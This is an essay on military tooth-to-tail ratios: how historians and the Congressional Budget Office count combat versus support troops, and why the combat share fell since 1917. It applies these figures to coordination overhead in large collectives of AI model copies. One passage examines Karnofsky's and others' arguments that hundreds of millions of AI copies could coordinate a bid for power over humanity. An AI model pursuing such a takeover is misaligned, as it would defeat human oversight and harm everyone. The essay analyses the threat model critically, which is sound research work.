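# Tooth-to-tail ratios: how much of a large force goes to support and coordination, and what that implies for AI collectives

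## What the tooth and the tail are, and why the ratio is applied to AI

The tooth-to-tail ratio compares the number of troops in a military force who fight with the number who do everything else. The fighters are the tooth, and the tail is the drivers, mechanics, medics, cooks, clerks and staff officers who support and direct them. A modern army needs so many of these people that most of its members never fire at an enemy.

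The ratio is relevant to AI because a company that has built one capable AI system can run many copies of it. An army of a million soldiers has fewer than a million fighters, since some soldiers do support and coordination. Some writers reason from the number of copies as if a million copies would do the work of a million people, but it is reasonable to ask whether the copies would fall short in the same way, and by how much.

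### Three kinds of tail

John McGrath, a historian at the US Army's Combat Studies Institute, studied American forces abroad from the First World War to Iraq. His book *The Other End of the Spear* (2007) counts as combat units those whose main job is to fight the enemy: infantry, armor, artillery, attack helicopters, combat engineers and a few others. A unit's job matters more than its name, so military police who escort convoys through a country with no safe rear area belong to the tooth, while those who guard a prison for American soldiers awaiting court-martial belong to the tail.

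Everyone else falls into one of three groups. Logistics is the supply, transport, ammunition, maintenance and medical work done directly for units in operation. The amount a force needs depends on what its fighters carry and drive. A tank battalion, for example, needs more mechanics and ammunition trucks than a battalion on foot. Life support is the work of running bases, including construction, recreation, pay and legal offices, and the post newspaper. It sustains people through a long deployment and stays in place while fighting units come and go. McGrath judges, however, that combat units could usually complete their missions without it.

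The third group, headquarters, consists of troops who command and administer other troops. McGrath places it somewhere between the fighters and their support. Supply and base units have headquarters too, so part of the tail directs other parts of the tail. Of the three groups, headquarters is closest to what an engineer or economist would call coordination, so its percentage of the force, the headquarters share, is the military number most obviously relevant to AI.

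### From a share to a ratio

The proportion of combat troops can be given as a percentage or as a ratio, and the two are easy to confuse. The combat share is combat troops as a percentage of the whole force. The tooth-to-tail ratio compares combat troops with only the rest of the force, and is usually written as 1 to x.

The Congressional Budget Office's *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2021), a primer for American legislators, puts an armored brigade in the regular Army at about 4,040 soldiers. The number rises to about 16,330 with the units that support the brigade and its portion of the recruiting, training and administration behind them. The combat share is therefore 25 percent. The remaining 12,290 people are the tail, so the tooth-to-tail ratio is about 1 to 3.

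If s is the combat share written as a fraction and the ratio is 1 to x, then x = (1 − s) / s and s = 1 / (1 + x). A ratio of 1 to 3 means that one soldier in four fights, not one in three. McGrath's highest combat share for the period since 1941, 39 percent, is a ratio of about 1 to 1.6.

Ratios also exaggerate changes when the combat share is small. A fall in that share from 50 to 25 percent changes the ratio from 1:1 to 1:3. A fall from 10 to 5 percent moves far fewer people but changes the ratio from 1:9 to 1:19. Percentages are safer for comparing forces, though they still depend on who is counted as tooth. The budget office counts the whole brigade, including cooks and staff, whereas McGrath would exclude the cooks and staff.

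### Copies, weights, context and tokens

The AI systems in question are mostly language models, programs that take in text and other data and produce text, including computer code and commands to other software. Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the program does well at the tasks its developers set. The weights hold whatever the model has learned, including languages, programming skill, general knowledge and habits. Training is expensive, but running the finished model is far cheaper, and the developer can load the same weights onto as many machines as it can pay for.

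An AI collective is a large number of instances, or running copies of a model, working towards common ends. Most are copies of the same model, so they start with the same weights and the same abilities. In an army or firm, by contrast, recruits arrive knowing different things, and somebody has to teach them whatever else they need to know.

Copies of a model have identical weights, so they do not need to train one another. They still need to brief one another, because they do not automatically share context, the text and data that an instance has in view while it works. Suppose one instance reads a company's accounts and finds an error in the March figures. Ten thousand other copies could have found the same error, but none has it in view until the first instance writes it down or passes on the file and that copy reads it.

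The effort of briefing language models is naturally measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads or writes one at a time. A token is often a short word or part of a longer one. The more tokens an instance handles, the more computing it uses, so tokens can measure effort much as working hours do for people. If one instance writes a memo of 1,000 tokens and 500 other instances read it, the collective uses 1,000 tokens on writing and 500,000 on reading before any instance acts on the contents. This is worthwhile if the memo saves each reader a long search, but a single worker with the whole job in view would not have needed to use those tokens.

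### What the count of copies leaves out

Holden Karnofsky (2022) makes the argument from numbers unusually explicitly in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He sets aside machines far cleverer than people and asks whether AI systems of roughly human ability could overpower humanity simply by being numerous. Using figures from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that the first such system takes about 10^30 computing operations to train and about 10^14 operations per second to run. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year each.

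That would be more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this number as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more cheaply. He concludes that a hostile population of this size with human-like skills would be a problem for civilization.

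The argument assumes that the copies coordinate. Karnofsky acknowledges in a footnote that he does not go into how, and mentions that they could open email accounts and write to each other. This is a fair answer to whether they could communicate at all, but it includes no estimate of how much of their time the emails would take.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses a similar picture in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of instances of one model, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and asks the reader to imagine it as 50 million people more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. The copies can work independently on unrelated tasks or together, as human colleagues would. If a million copies answer separate customers, they barely need to coordinate, so their number is a good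 guide to their output. That number needs a much larger discount if they are designing one aircraft or running one military campaign, because they constantly depend on each other's decisions. A bid for power would mostly require this second kind of work, and if the copies collaborate as humans do, they presumably run into some of the same problems.

Others expect much less of that trouble. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes a handful of companies, each running one to three of its smartest AIs in a million copies, and counts the result as about ten minds. Counting by model makes sense for his concern, which is whose values would direct the world, but it doesn't settle how a million copies would divide up a job, since copies with the same aims can still lack each other's information. Dwarkesh Patel goes further in his essay *What fully automated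 firms will look like*. He expects copying and merging to make communication inside an AI firm nearly effortless, though he gives his picture only a 25 percent chance of being roughly right.

The question is what fraction of a very large AI collective would do the work itself, and how that fraction would change as the collective grew. The share lost to overhead matters less if it is the same at every size. If only a quarter of Karnofsky's several hundred million copies did the work itself, the same as the combat share of the armored brigade, they would still outnumber the entire US military by more than 25 to 1. That comparison favors the humans, because the military's headcount includes its tail. Overhead alone would have to absorb about 99 percent of the copies to bring the rest down to the size of the US armed forces.

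A fixed overhead of 75 percent would still matter for estimating how much research or production a given number of copies would yield. But the claim that numbers alone could be decisive depends almost entirely on whether the share lost to overhead rises as the collective grows.

### Support and coordination loss

The word "tail" is confusing because people use it for both the support that makes the tooth stronger and the effort a group loses because many members have to act together.

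An army's tail mostly provides support. The Congressional Budget Office compares combat units to the point of a spear and everything behind them to the shaft, without which the point is not much of a weapon. Major Jonathan Buckland, in the Modern War Institute's *The Glass Backbone*, objects to the ratio itself because it makes logistics look like waste to be cut. He cites the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, when mechanized units advanced hundreds of miles and outran their fuel, ammunition and winter clothing, partly because German trains could not use the Soviet rail gauge. He attributes the halt before Moscow mainly to supply, which gives the Red Army rather little credit, but the German forces did depend on supply as he describes. Lieutenant General Raymond Mason, then the US Army's chief logistician, made the same complaint in the Army News Service's *Tail as important as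 tooth in combat, says top logistician* (2014), where he called it risky just to repeat "reduce the tail".

A long tail like this does not show that large forces are inefficient. A diseconomy of scale occurs when each unit of output takes more resources as the organization grows. If one supported brigade takes 16,330 people and ten take 163,300, the tail is three quarters of the force in both cases and there is no diseconomy of scale. If ten brigades took 200,000, the additional 36,700 people would be a diseconomy of scale.

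The budget office assumes something close to the proportional case. It treats nearly all of the US military's operating costs as rising and falling with the number of combat units, so that a force 10 percent smaller would eventually cost almost 10 percent less to run. More soldiers need more recruiters, trainers and doctors. The office also notes that when defense budgets shrank in the past, most activities shrank with them, although in the early 1990s the cuts in overhead came several years after the cuts in forces.

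This is good evidence that the tail is not mostly fixed overhead. It is weaker evidence that larger forces are no less efficient, because the office assigns overhead to each unit in proportion to its personnel, and that method could not reveal overhead that grew faster than the force.

Coordination loss, unlike support, consists of the work of dividing a job, assigning the parts, keeping people informed, checking that the parts fit and putting them together. The resources used for this work are the group's coordination overhead. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a single worker with unlimited time would still need the activity. A lone soldier still needs food and ammunition, and a lone AI instance still needs electricity and a working chip, but neither needs meetings. Coordination is the only kind of tail that is a diseconomy of scale. A group of one does no coordination, so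 the share of resources that goes to it must rise at some point as members join. Whether that share levels off or keeps climbing is an open question.

No military category isolates coordination. Headquarters come nearest, but much of their work is support, such as telling an artillery battery where the enemy is, which lets it do more damage than several batteries that have to guess. Fighters also spend time coordinating, in briefings and on the radio, but personnel tables list them as tooth. Counting instances in an AI collective has the same problem, because a copy assigned to write code may spend half its tokens reading messages from other copies. Counting tokens would separate coordination from other work, provided somebody recorded what each token was for.

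## Counting the tail of an army

Because armies do not record their soldiers as tooth or tail, historians have to work out the ratio from lists of the units present and official tables of how many people belong in each, and the answer depends on several decisions they make in doing so. For American forces in Iraq in January 2005, the same combat soldiers make up 40 percent of the total on one count and 11 percent on another. Someone who used a military figure as a first guess at the overhead of an AI collective could therefore start from 60 percent or 89 percent, depending on the counting method.

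### From a list of units to a combat share

Counting an army's tail starts with choosing which force to count. Smaller American ground units combine to form larger ones. According to the Congressional Budget Office, a company has about 60 to 200 people, a battalion 400 to 1,000, a combat brigade 4,000 to 4,700 and a division 12,000 to 16,000. The theater is larger still, and here means everything the army has sent to one war. The largest force is the whole army, including everyone at home or posted elsewhere.

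Larger forces usually have proportionally larger tails, because ports, depots and big hospitals serve many divisions without belonging to any of them. Combat troops made up 49 percent of the US Army's 1986 armored division by McGrath's count, but only about 30 percent of the whole force the Army sent to the Gulf War in 1991. Both figures are valid, since the first covers the troops one commander has at hand and the second covers everyone the country had to send.

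McGrath next sorts the units by their main job into four groups: combat, headquarters, logistics and life support. He classifies each company as a whole and divides anything larger into its parts. Most cases are easy, but some depend on judgment. For example, he counts medical evacuation helicopters as logistics, and American advisers to a foreign army's combat units as combat troops. A single choice can change the ratio a great deal. About 13 percent of the American force in France in 1918 were engineers outside the divisions, and McGrath counts them all as combat troops, though he admits in a note that some maintained railroads.

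McGrath excludes a combat battalion's clerks, mechanics and staff from the tooth, and counts a scout platoon as combat troops even if it belongs to a headquarters company. Army planners designing the new armored division expected 77.5 percent of it to be combat troops, but they included the staffs and supply troops of combat battalions in that figure. McGrath's figure of 49 percent is for the division as the Army fielded it. Changes to the design may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from how the two counts treat those battalions.

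McGrath counts many of the people he removes from battalions as headquarters. That category includes most communications (signal) units, most military intelligence units, administrative companies and bands. In the brigade design that the Army introduced in 2004, a battalion of about 500 people contained the brigade's staff, the battalion's own staff, a signal company and an intelligence company, and he counts all these kinds of unit as headquarters.

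Carrying messages between units is coordination by almost any definition, but intelligence work is mostly support. A headquarters share of 24 percent therefore does not mean that a quarter of the force spends its time coordinating.

The remaining decision is whether to count civilians or people based outside the country where the war is. Contractors may do jobs that soldiers used to do, and a base across the border may be there mainly to supply the war. McGrath puts the combat share of the US Army in South Korea in 1953 at 42 percent, or 33 percent when he includes the supply base in Japan.

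### Iraq in January 2005, counted four ways

The US Army had 135,000 soldiers in Iraq in January 2005. McGrath places 53,768 of them, or 40 percent, in units whose main job was combat. When he also counts 58,000 civilian contractors, 30,000 in logistics and 28,000 in life support, the combat share drops to 28 percent.

Many of the supply units for the war were in Kuwait, where the Army had roughly 30,000 more soldiers. About 9 percent of them were combat troops, which adds some 2,700 people to the tooth and more than 27,000 to the tail. Including them lowers the combat share to 25 percent. Finally, McGrath compares the combat troops in Iraq with the whole active Army of 488,579 members and gets 11 percent.

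| Force counted | Combat troops | Total | Combat share | Tooth-to-tail ratio | Headquarters share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers in Iraq | 53,768 | 135,000 | 40% | 1 to 1.5 | 24% |
| Soldiers and contractors in Iraq | 53,768 | 193,000 | 28% | 1 to 2.6 | 17% |
| The same, with soldiers in Kuwait | about 56,500 | 223,000 | 25% | about 1 to 3 | 18% |
| Combat troops in Iraq against the whole active Army | 53,768 | 488,579 | 11% | 1 to 8.1 | not given |

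For most purposes the count that gives a combat share of 25 percent is the best of the four, because it includes the contractors and the troops in Kuwait, who were there to keep the force in Iraq going. Its weak point is the number of contractors, since estimates at the time varied and McGrath took his total from an earlier book of his own. If there were only half as many contractors, the combat share would be 29 percent, so his total would have to be much further off for the share to return to 40 percent.

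The 11 percent figure is much less useful because it mostly measures how much of the Army was fighting in Iraq that month. It counts every infantryman in Germany or Texas as part of the tail of the war in Iraq. It also leaves the National Guard and the Army Reserve out of the total, although the Army had activated parts of both.

The headquarters share falls from 24 to 17 percent when McGrath includes contractors, because he assigns all 58,000 of them to logistics or life support, though he says some undoubtedly worked in headquarters. The contracting companies presumably also had managers and schedulers in Iraq, whom he doesn't count separately. The fall therefore doesn't show that the larger force needed proportionally less coordination.

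### Counting by divisions

The percentages above come from McGrath's functional ratio, which requires going through a force unit by unit. He also uses a quicker method, the operational ratio, which needs only the total strength of the force, the number of divisions in it and the standard size of a division. Dividing the total strength by the number of divisions gives the operational slice, the number of people it takes to field one division. Dividing the size of a division by the slice gives the share of the force that belongs to divisions.

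Dividing the 135,000 soldiers in Iraq by the equivalent of four divisions gives a slice of 33,750. A standard division had 17,104 soldiers, or 51 percent of the slice. For the whole active Army, with ten divisions, the slice was about 48,860, and a standard division made up 35 percent of it. After the Army made the brigade its basic fighting unit, McGrath did the same calculation with brigades.

The operational ratio is easy to calculate for almost any army, but it is a crude measure of who fights. It counts a division's mechanics and clerks as tooth and combat units outside the divisions as tail. There is no reason to expect these opposite errors to cancel. In the Second World War, General Lesley McNair, who organized the U.S. Army's ground forces, kept many tank and artillery battalions outside the divisions so that commanders could attach them where needed. At the end of the war, 20 percent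 of the Army was in divisions, but the combat share in the European theater was 39 percent.

Army planners have also used the term "operational slice" more narrowly. In the 1980s it meant a division of 17,500 plus the 7,800 combat troops and 22,100 support troops set aside to help it, or 47,400 in total. McGrath's slice is a share of the whole force, including people whose work has nothing to do with a division. The two kinds of slice can be similar in size, so they are easy to confuse.

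### How published ratios go wrong

Claims about the Vietnam War show how widely ratios can vary when they circulate without the headcounts behind them. McGrath found published ratios from 1 to 4 up to 1 to 11, almost always without data, and 1 to 10 was the most common. A widely copied table gives 1 to 12.9.

McGrath's own count for April 1968 is 113,030 combat troops out of 324,030 Army troops in the country, or 35 percent. That is slightly less than two other soldiers for each combat soldier. A ratio of 1 to 10 would leave fewer than 30,000 combat soldiers, but the seven divisions there had about 68,000 by their official tables.

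His numbers are slightly inconsistent. He gives the theater's total as 305,156 in one place and 324,030 in another, and the combat troops he lists inside and outside the divisions add up to 119,427 instead of 113,030. But every combination of these figures gives a combat share between 35 and 39 percent, so the discrepancies don't change the conclusion.

The ratio of 1 to 12.9 almost certainly comes from mistakenly using the total for the whole US Army, which had 1,570,343 members at the time. The figure of 113,030 is 7.2 percent of that, which gives a ratio of 1 to 12.9. Twelve of the Army's 19 divisions were outside Vietnam, and this calculation counts all of their infantry and tank crews as tail. McGrath includes the 7.2 percent in a chart of combat troops as a share of the whole Army and warns that such figures are skewed because they leave out combat forces elsewhere, but people can easily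 lose that warning when they copy the number into a table.

McGrath himself makes a different mistake when he converts shares into ratios. He gives the 40 percent combat share in Iraq as a "combat to noncombat" ratio of 1 to 2.5, but 2.5 is the whole force divided by the combat troops. The correct ratio is 1 to 1.5. He does the same for the Gulf War, where 30 percent becomes 1 to 3.3 instead of 1 to 2.3, though he converts correctly elsewhere. The mistake is hard to spot because the wrong ratio looks plausible. Converting 1 to 2.5 back into a share gives 29 percent, which is very close to the true figure for Iraq with contractors included.

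Even correct arithmetic would leave other errors, because the records list soldiers by unit rather than by the work they do. Commanders often take people from combat units for guard duty, driving or office work, which soldiers call taking them "out of hide". These people are still counted as combat troops, so the real tail is longer than the records suggest. McGrath looked for anecdotes about this but could not measure it. If one in ten of the combat soldiers in Iraq was doing other work, the combat share there was 36 percent instead of 40.

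Two combat brigades in Iraq in 2005 were there mainly to guard large supply bases and the convoys between them. McGrath reasonably counts them as tooth, since they were armed and expected to fight. But the Army needed them as guards only because its tail was so large, and a smaller tail would have freed some of them for other operations.

### The Nunn Amendment

In 1974 the US Congress tried to change the ratio by law. Its members worried about the growth of Soviet forces in central Europe and thought the American forces facing them had too many headquarters and support troops. Senator Sam Nunn of Georgia sponsored an amendment that, as McGrath reports, ordered the military to cut its noncombat strength in Europe by 18,000. The Army's share was 12,175 positions, which it could either eliminate or replace with combat positions.

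In the amendment, Congress defined combat troops by the unit they served in. Combat units were battalions and smaller units of infantry, armor, artillery, combat engineers, aviation and a few other kinds, but not headquarters above the battalion. Congress therefore counted a mechanic in a tank battalion as tooth, whereas McGrath counts the same mechanic as tail.

McGrath applies his own definition to the Army in Germany in March 1974 and finds that 51,170 of its 186,822 positions, or 27 percent, were combat positions. Cutting 12,175 noncombat positions would have raised the share to 29 percent, and replacing them with combat positions would have raised it to 34 percent. He concludes that Congress considered 29 to 34 percent the minimum acceptable combat share, and he uses this range to judge later deployments, including the one in Iraq.

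This reads too much into the amendment. The passage McGrath quotes orders a cut of a certain number of positions, not a percentage, and he says there is no direct indication of how Congress settled on its figure. The percentages also depend on his stricter definition. Under Congress's definition, the share in Germany would almost certainly have been above 27 percent before the cut. The range fairly describes what the cut would have done to the Army in Germany, but it is weak evidence of how many combat troops an army needs.

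The Army's response shows that a ratio can improve without a matching change in the work. It chose to replace the positions, and between 1974 and 1976 it grew from the equivalent of 13.5 divisions to 16 with slightly fewer soldiers. The operational slice fell from 58,024 soldiers to 48,714, and the share of the Army in divisions rose from 28 to 34 percent. But McGrath says the Army did this largely by moving support units, and some combat units, into the reserves. The active total excludes reservists, so some of the tail was no longer counted. Many senior officers thought the Army had cut its remaining support too far.

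### People per brigade

The Congressional Budget Office, or CBO, approaches the problem from the other end. It treats the combat brigade as the thing the Army produces and asks how many people it takes to field one. The people in the brigade are "direct" personnel. Those in other units that would deploy to support it are "indirect", and the brigade's portion of recruiting, training, medical care and administration is "overhead". The office's 2021 primer gives these numbers for an armored brigade in the regular Army and one in the National Guard, whose members mostly serve part-time:

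| | Regular Army | National Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4,040 | 4,220 |
| Indirect | 8,410 | 8,410 |
| Overhead | 3,880 | 990 |
| Total | 16,330 | 13,620 |
| Direct share of total | 25% | 31% |

The Congressional Budget Office's Interactive Force Structure Tool, a web page last updated in May 2025, still uses all three categories. In CBO's 2016 edition, the regular brigade had much the same share of direct personnel, with 4,200 out of 17,450, or 24 percent.

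The regular brigade's direct share is 32 percent if one counts only people who would deploy, and 25 percent with overhead included. The Guard brigade's share with overhead is 31 percent, mostly because the office assigns it only a quarter as much overhead. The two brigades have nearly the same number of their own troops and the same number of supporting troops in the field. The difference between 25 and 31 percent therefore mostly reflects how the two parts of the Army recruit, train and administer their people, rather than how efficiently they fight.

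These shares are not comparable with McGrath's, because the two methods classify both the brigade and its support differently. By his count, only 43 percent of the troops in the 2004 armored brigade design were combat troops. At that rate, about 1,740 of the 4,040 people in the budget office's brigade would count as tooth. But the office's 8,410 indirect personnel include artillery and attack helicopter crews, whom McGrath would also count as tooth. Without knowing how many people are in those crews, we cannot convert one figure into the other.

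Totals for the whole Army are even harder to interpret. The Congressional Budget Office lists 363,000 of the Army's 1,016,000 military personnel, including reservists, under combat units. That is 36 percent, well above the 25 percent for the regular armored brigade. But adding up the direct personnel in all the brigades gives only about 254,000 people, or 25 percent of the Army. The other 109,000 or so presumably come from activities that the office could not assign to any brigade as support and therefore treats as combat units. These include special forces, but also construction engineers and some command-and-control work.

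The personnel figures for a brigade also leave out civilians. The Department of Defense employs about 800,000 of them, nearly all in overhead. Cost figures include their pay, along with support contractors and the expense of running equipment. The regular armored brigade itself accounts for $690 million of the $3,160 million total annual cost, or 22 percent. Overhead makes up 24 percent of the people but 43 percent of the cost. Cost is probably the better model for an AI collective, because its effort is easier to count in tokens than in workers.

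Each of the budget office's three categories includes some coordination. The brigade's own staff counts as direct, its share of a corps headquarters (the level above a division) as indirect, and administrators at home as overhead. McGrath counts headquarters separately, so his count is more useful than the budget office's for comparison with AI, even though his headquarters column also includes signal and intelligence units.

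### A checklist for published ratios

A ratio with no headcounts behind it is hard to check at all. Where the headcounts are available, these are the main things to look for:

- **The same force on both sides.** If the total is the whole army, the combat troops should come from the whole army too.
- **Units or jobs.** A count of combat units includes their cooks, clerks and mechanics. A count by job leaves them out and gives a lower share.
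- **The borderline units.** Artillery, aviation, engineers, signals and intelligence are large enough to change the result, and different authors put them in different places.
- **People outside the total.** Contractors, civilians, reservists and bases in neighboring countries may all be doing part of the work.
- **Official or actual duties.** Tables of organization show the jobs that soldiers are supposed to have, and some of them will be doing something else.
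- **The conversion.** If one combat soldier in every x appears as a ratio of 1 to x, the author has divided the whole force by the combat troops.

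## What the record shows since 1917, and why the tail grew

McGrath made the same unit-by-unit count for seven American forces abroad, from France in 1918 to Iraq in 2005. The combat share fell from 53 percent to 25 percent over that period. Part of the fall comes from how he counted, and the rest has several causes. Their relative importance matters for AI because some would not apply to copies of a model, while others would.

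| Force | Total strength | Combat share | Logistics and life support | Headquarters share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1918 | 1,866,000 | 53% | 39% | 8% |
| Europe, 1945 | 2,157,000 | 39% | 45% | 16% |
| Korea and Japan, 1953 | 355,000 | 33% | 43% | 24% |
| Vietnam, 1968 | 324,000 | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Germany, 1974 | 187,000 | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 334,000 | 30% | 42% | 28% |
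| Iraq and Kuwait, 2005, with contractors | 223,000 | 25% | 57% | 18% |

The table combines logistics and life support because older records often do not separate them.

The tail grew between 1945 and 1974, as the combat share fell by 12 percentage points and the headquarters share rose by 22, while supply and base troops became a smaller part of the force. From 1974 to 2005 the combat share barely moved, but the makeup of the tail changed. The headquarters share dropped by 20 points, and the share in logistics and life support rose by 22.

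McGrath estimates that the combat share has fallen by about 2.16 percentage points per campaign since 1945. At that rate it would reach zero after another dozen campaigns, so the figure can't serve as a long-term forecast. He suspects that the combat share in Iraq was already close to the minimum.

### Before 1917

In 1776 a Continental Army infantry regiment had 733 men and a headquarters of 13 officers and specialists, less than 2 percent of the total. McGrath says the proportion stayed about the same through the nineteenth century. By 1918 an infantry regiment of 3,770 had a headquarters company of 349, or 9 percent, partly because the company included the regiment's communications platoon.

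Larger units had tiny headquarters too. At the start of the Civil War, Congress allowed four staff officers for a division and six for a brigade, and in 1862 it allowed seven for a corps. Generals who needed more help took it from the units below them, so some men listed as fighters were doing staff work.

The tail of these early armies is even harder to measure because much of it consisted of camp followers, civilians who traveled with the army. They included wives who cooked, washed and nursed, as well as servants, hired wagon drivers, and sutlers, who sold soldiers food and drink. Some European armies of the seventeenth century had as many followers as soldiers. The American army of 1776 had far fewer, but its regimental tables left them out as well.

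If everyone outside the headquarters of the 1776 regiment was a fighter, its combat share was 98 percent. Counting one camp follower for every two soldiers would lower that to 65 percent, and counting one for every soldier would lower it to 49 percent, below McGrath's figure for 1918. Some of the tail's growth before the First World War therefore came from armies putting into uniform people who had already accompanied them as civilians. The use of civilian contractors in Iraq partly reversed this.

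### How much of the decline is real

The largest drop in the combat share in McGrath's series, from 53 to 39 percent, comes between the two world wars. But he counts all 241,613 engineers outside the divisions in 1918 as combat troops. Moving them all to logistics lowers that year's combat share to about 40 percent, and the drop nearly disappears.

The true figure is probably in between. In his chart of the 1945 force in Europe, McGrath lists 169 engineer units under combat and 115 under logistics. Dividing the engineers of 1918 in the same proportion gives a combat share of about 47 percent for 1918. This is rough because the units differed in size, but it treats the two wars more consistently than he does.

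The American tail in France in 1918 also included the Frenchmen who ran the country's working ports and railroads, though American troop totals don't count them. The force of 1944, by contrast, had to land on defended beaches and bring much more with it.

Even with this help, the tail of 1918 was probably too short. The first American plans made support troops 20 percent of the force, and in September 1917 planners raised that to 33 percent. By November 1918 the supply service was so short of people that the army broke up a newly arrived combat division to reinforce it. The force in Europe had the opposite problem in the winter of 1944–45, when infantry losses were higher than planners expected and commanders had to turn support troops into infantrymen. So a force's actual combat share may not be the share it needed.

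The 2005 figure includes contractors, but the earlier ones do not. Counting only soldiers in Iraq and Kuwait gives a combat share of 34 percent, almost the same as in Korea and Vietnam. The series since 1945 is then 39, 33, 35, 27, 30 and 34 percent, which shows no steady decline after Korea.

The contractors in Iraq belong in the count, but earlier wars had contractors too. Carter's 1997 paper for the US Army War College, *The Tooth to Tail Ratio*, mentions private companies that supported the war in Vietnam. If they had 55,000 people there, counting them lowers the combat share in Vietnam from 35 percent to 30.

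Carter also explains why the official numbers are a poor guide to how much support an army needs. In his account, army planners first decide how many combat units the national strategy requires, then add support units according to fixed rules. If the total exceeds the army's permitted size, they cut support. The work still has to be done, so the army turns to civilians, contractors or the host country, which the planning process doesn't count. Carter had a reason to stress this, since he was arguing for more support troops, but his account fits what happened in Iraq.

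McGrath's figures for infantry divisions avoid most of these problems, since they leave out the engineers, the ports and the contractors.

| Infantry division | Strength | Combat share | Logistics | Headquarters share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 | 28,105 | 78% | 14% | 7% |
| 1945 | 14,037 | 68% | 14% | 18% |
| 1953 | 20,036 | 62% | 18% | 20% |
| Vietnam, 1968 | 16,902 | 58% | 11% | 31% |

The combat share of these divisions did fall over the first fifty years, by 20 points. But the logistics share ended slightly lower than it began, while the headquarters share more than quadrupled. The logistics figure for 1968 is low partly because heavy equipment was removed from divisions going to Vietnam. Even so, most of the growth was in command, communications, intelligence and administration.

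### Other armies and later years

Figures for other countries are scarce and use a different method. *Improving the DoD's Tooth-to-Tail Ratio* (Gansler and Lucyshyn, 2014) cites a 2010 survey of 29 countries by the consulting firm McKinsey. On average, 26 percent of military personnel in those countries had combat roles, compared with 16 percent in the United States.

These percentages cover all the armed services and classify people by occupation, so they are not comparable with McGrath's. They also leave out civilians and contractors. Gansler and Lucyshyn treat the American figure as a sign of waste, and waste may explain some of it. But the United States also moves its forces across oceans and keeps the ships, aircraft and bases to do so. A country that expects to fight on its own border can rely on its civilian railroads and hospitals, which no military survey would count.

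The American combat share also fell over time, from 21 percent in 1997 to about 15 percent in 2011. Gansler and Lucyshyn give 298,000 combat personnel in the first year and 226,000 in the second, although the whole military grew slightly, from 1.42 to 1.46 million. A one-quarter drop in combat personnel is odd for a period that included two ground wars, and changes in how the services classify jobs may explain part of it.

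### Machines that need mechanics

McGrath attributes the largest shift in the ratio to mechanization. Trucks and tanks need fuel, spare parts and mechanics, and newer ones often need more. The M1 tank, for example, required three times as much fuel as its predecessor, the M60.

The clearest evidence is that infantry divisions fighting in Europe in 1945 had 20 logistics troops for every 100 combat troops, while armored divisions had 36. Both types belonged to the same army in the same war, so their equipment probably explains the difference.

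Mechanization explains much less about the series as a whole. McGrath finds it ironic that motorization changed logistics less than any other category. Logistics and life support rose from 39 to 45 percent of the force between the world wars, but that increase depends on how many of the engineers of 1918 were logistics troops. If all of them were, the share fell from 52 to 45 percent. The older army also needed support for its transport, because horses need fodder and people to look after them.

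Machines can also make the tail look longer by reducing the number of fighters. Carter quotes a senior officer who complained of too much tail because the Army had 38 "shooters" per square kilometer of combat zone in the Second World War and only three in the 1990s. The drop might instead mean that each shooter could cover far more ground. Suppose a force has 300 fighters and 700 supporters, and better weapons let 150 fighters do the same job. If the support stays the same, the combat share falls from 30 to 18 percent, though the force does the same work with fewer people.

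Something similar seems to have happened in civilian industry. Gansler and Lucyshyn compare the growth of military overhead to the rise in the share of workers in non-production jobs at American firms, from 18.6 percent in 1950 to 31.9 percent in 1987. But factories automated many production jobs over the same years, which would have raised the percentage even if the number of non-production workers had stayed the same. A falling combat share is therefore weak evidence of waste unless we also know how much each fighter can do.

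The US Army is now deliberately making this kind of exchange by converting most of its infantry brigades into "mobile" brigades, which have about 1,900 soldiers instead of 4,500, according to *Who Consolidates Gains?* (2026), an opinion piece in Small Wars Journal. Drones and sensors are supposed to make up the difference. The article argues that such a small brigade would wear out quickly and could not hold the ground it took, so the Army would have to send more brigades. It cites Afghanistan and Iraq, where American commanders kept asking for more troops despite having far better technology than their enemies.

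Whether the conversion saves people overall also depends on how many people support each brigade from elsewhere. If the old brigade relied on 9,000 such people and the new one needs just as many, the brigade's share of the total falls from 33 to 17 percent. The total falls by 2,600 people, or 19 percent, while the brigade itself shrinks by 58 percent.

### Crews for aircraft without pilots

Large drones are a good test of whether automation removes a tail or just moves it. In 2011 the Los Angeles Times reported, citing the Air Force, that it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours and 300 for the larger Global Hawk. An F-16 fighter, which has a pilot on board, needed fewer than 100 people per mission.

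The Predator figure covers a whole day and the F-16 figure covers a single flight, so it is misleading to cite them, as people often do, to show that unmanned aircraft need more people than manned ones. The Predator needed about 7 people per hour in the air. If an F-16 mission lasted four hours and took 80 people, it needed 20 per hour.

The figures do show that drones still needed people to operate and support them, even with no pilot in the cockpit. Pilots worked in shifts on the ground, mechanics maintained the aircraft, and analysts watched hours of video that a fighter would never have recorded. The drone produced much more information than the aircraft it replaced, and most of the new work came from using that information. If software watched the video instead, much of this tail would disappear.

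The small, cheap drones that both sides use in Ukraine need much smaller crews, but they need a steady supply of replacements. Many of the people who build, modify and repair them are civilians or volunteers, so an army's own headcount would leave out much of this tail, as with the camp followers.

### Supplying the suppliers

Support troops eat, travel and get sick, so they need support as well. A mechanic sent to repair tanks needs a cook, the cook needs a truck driver, and the truck needs a mechanic. Removing one kind of support can therefore affect many more people than those who provide it.

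McGrath's figures for Iraq and Kuwait give a rough idea of how much larger. For every 100 people in the force, including contractors, there were about 43 in logistics, 18 in headquarters and 13 in life support. Suppose that these proportions describe what every member of the force needs, whether or not that member fights. Then 1,000 fighters need 740 supporters, who need another 548, who need another 405, and so on. The sum is

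1,000 + 740 + 548 + 405 + … = 1,000 / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 3,846.

The combat share is 1,000 out of 3,846, or 26 percent. (Without rounding the inputs it is 25.)

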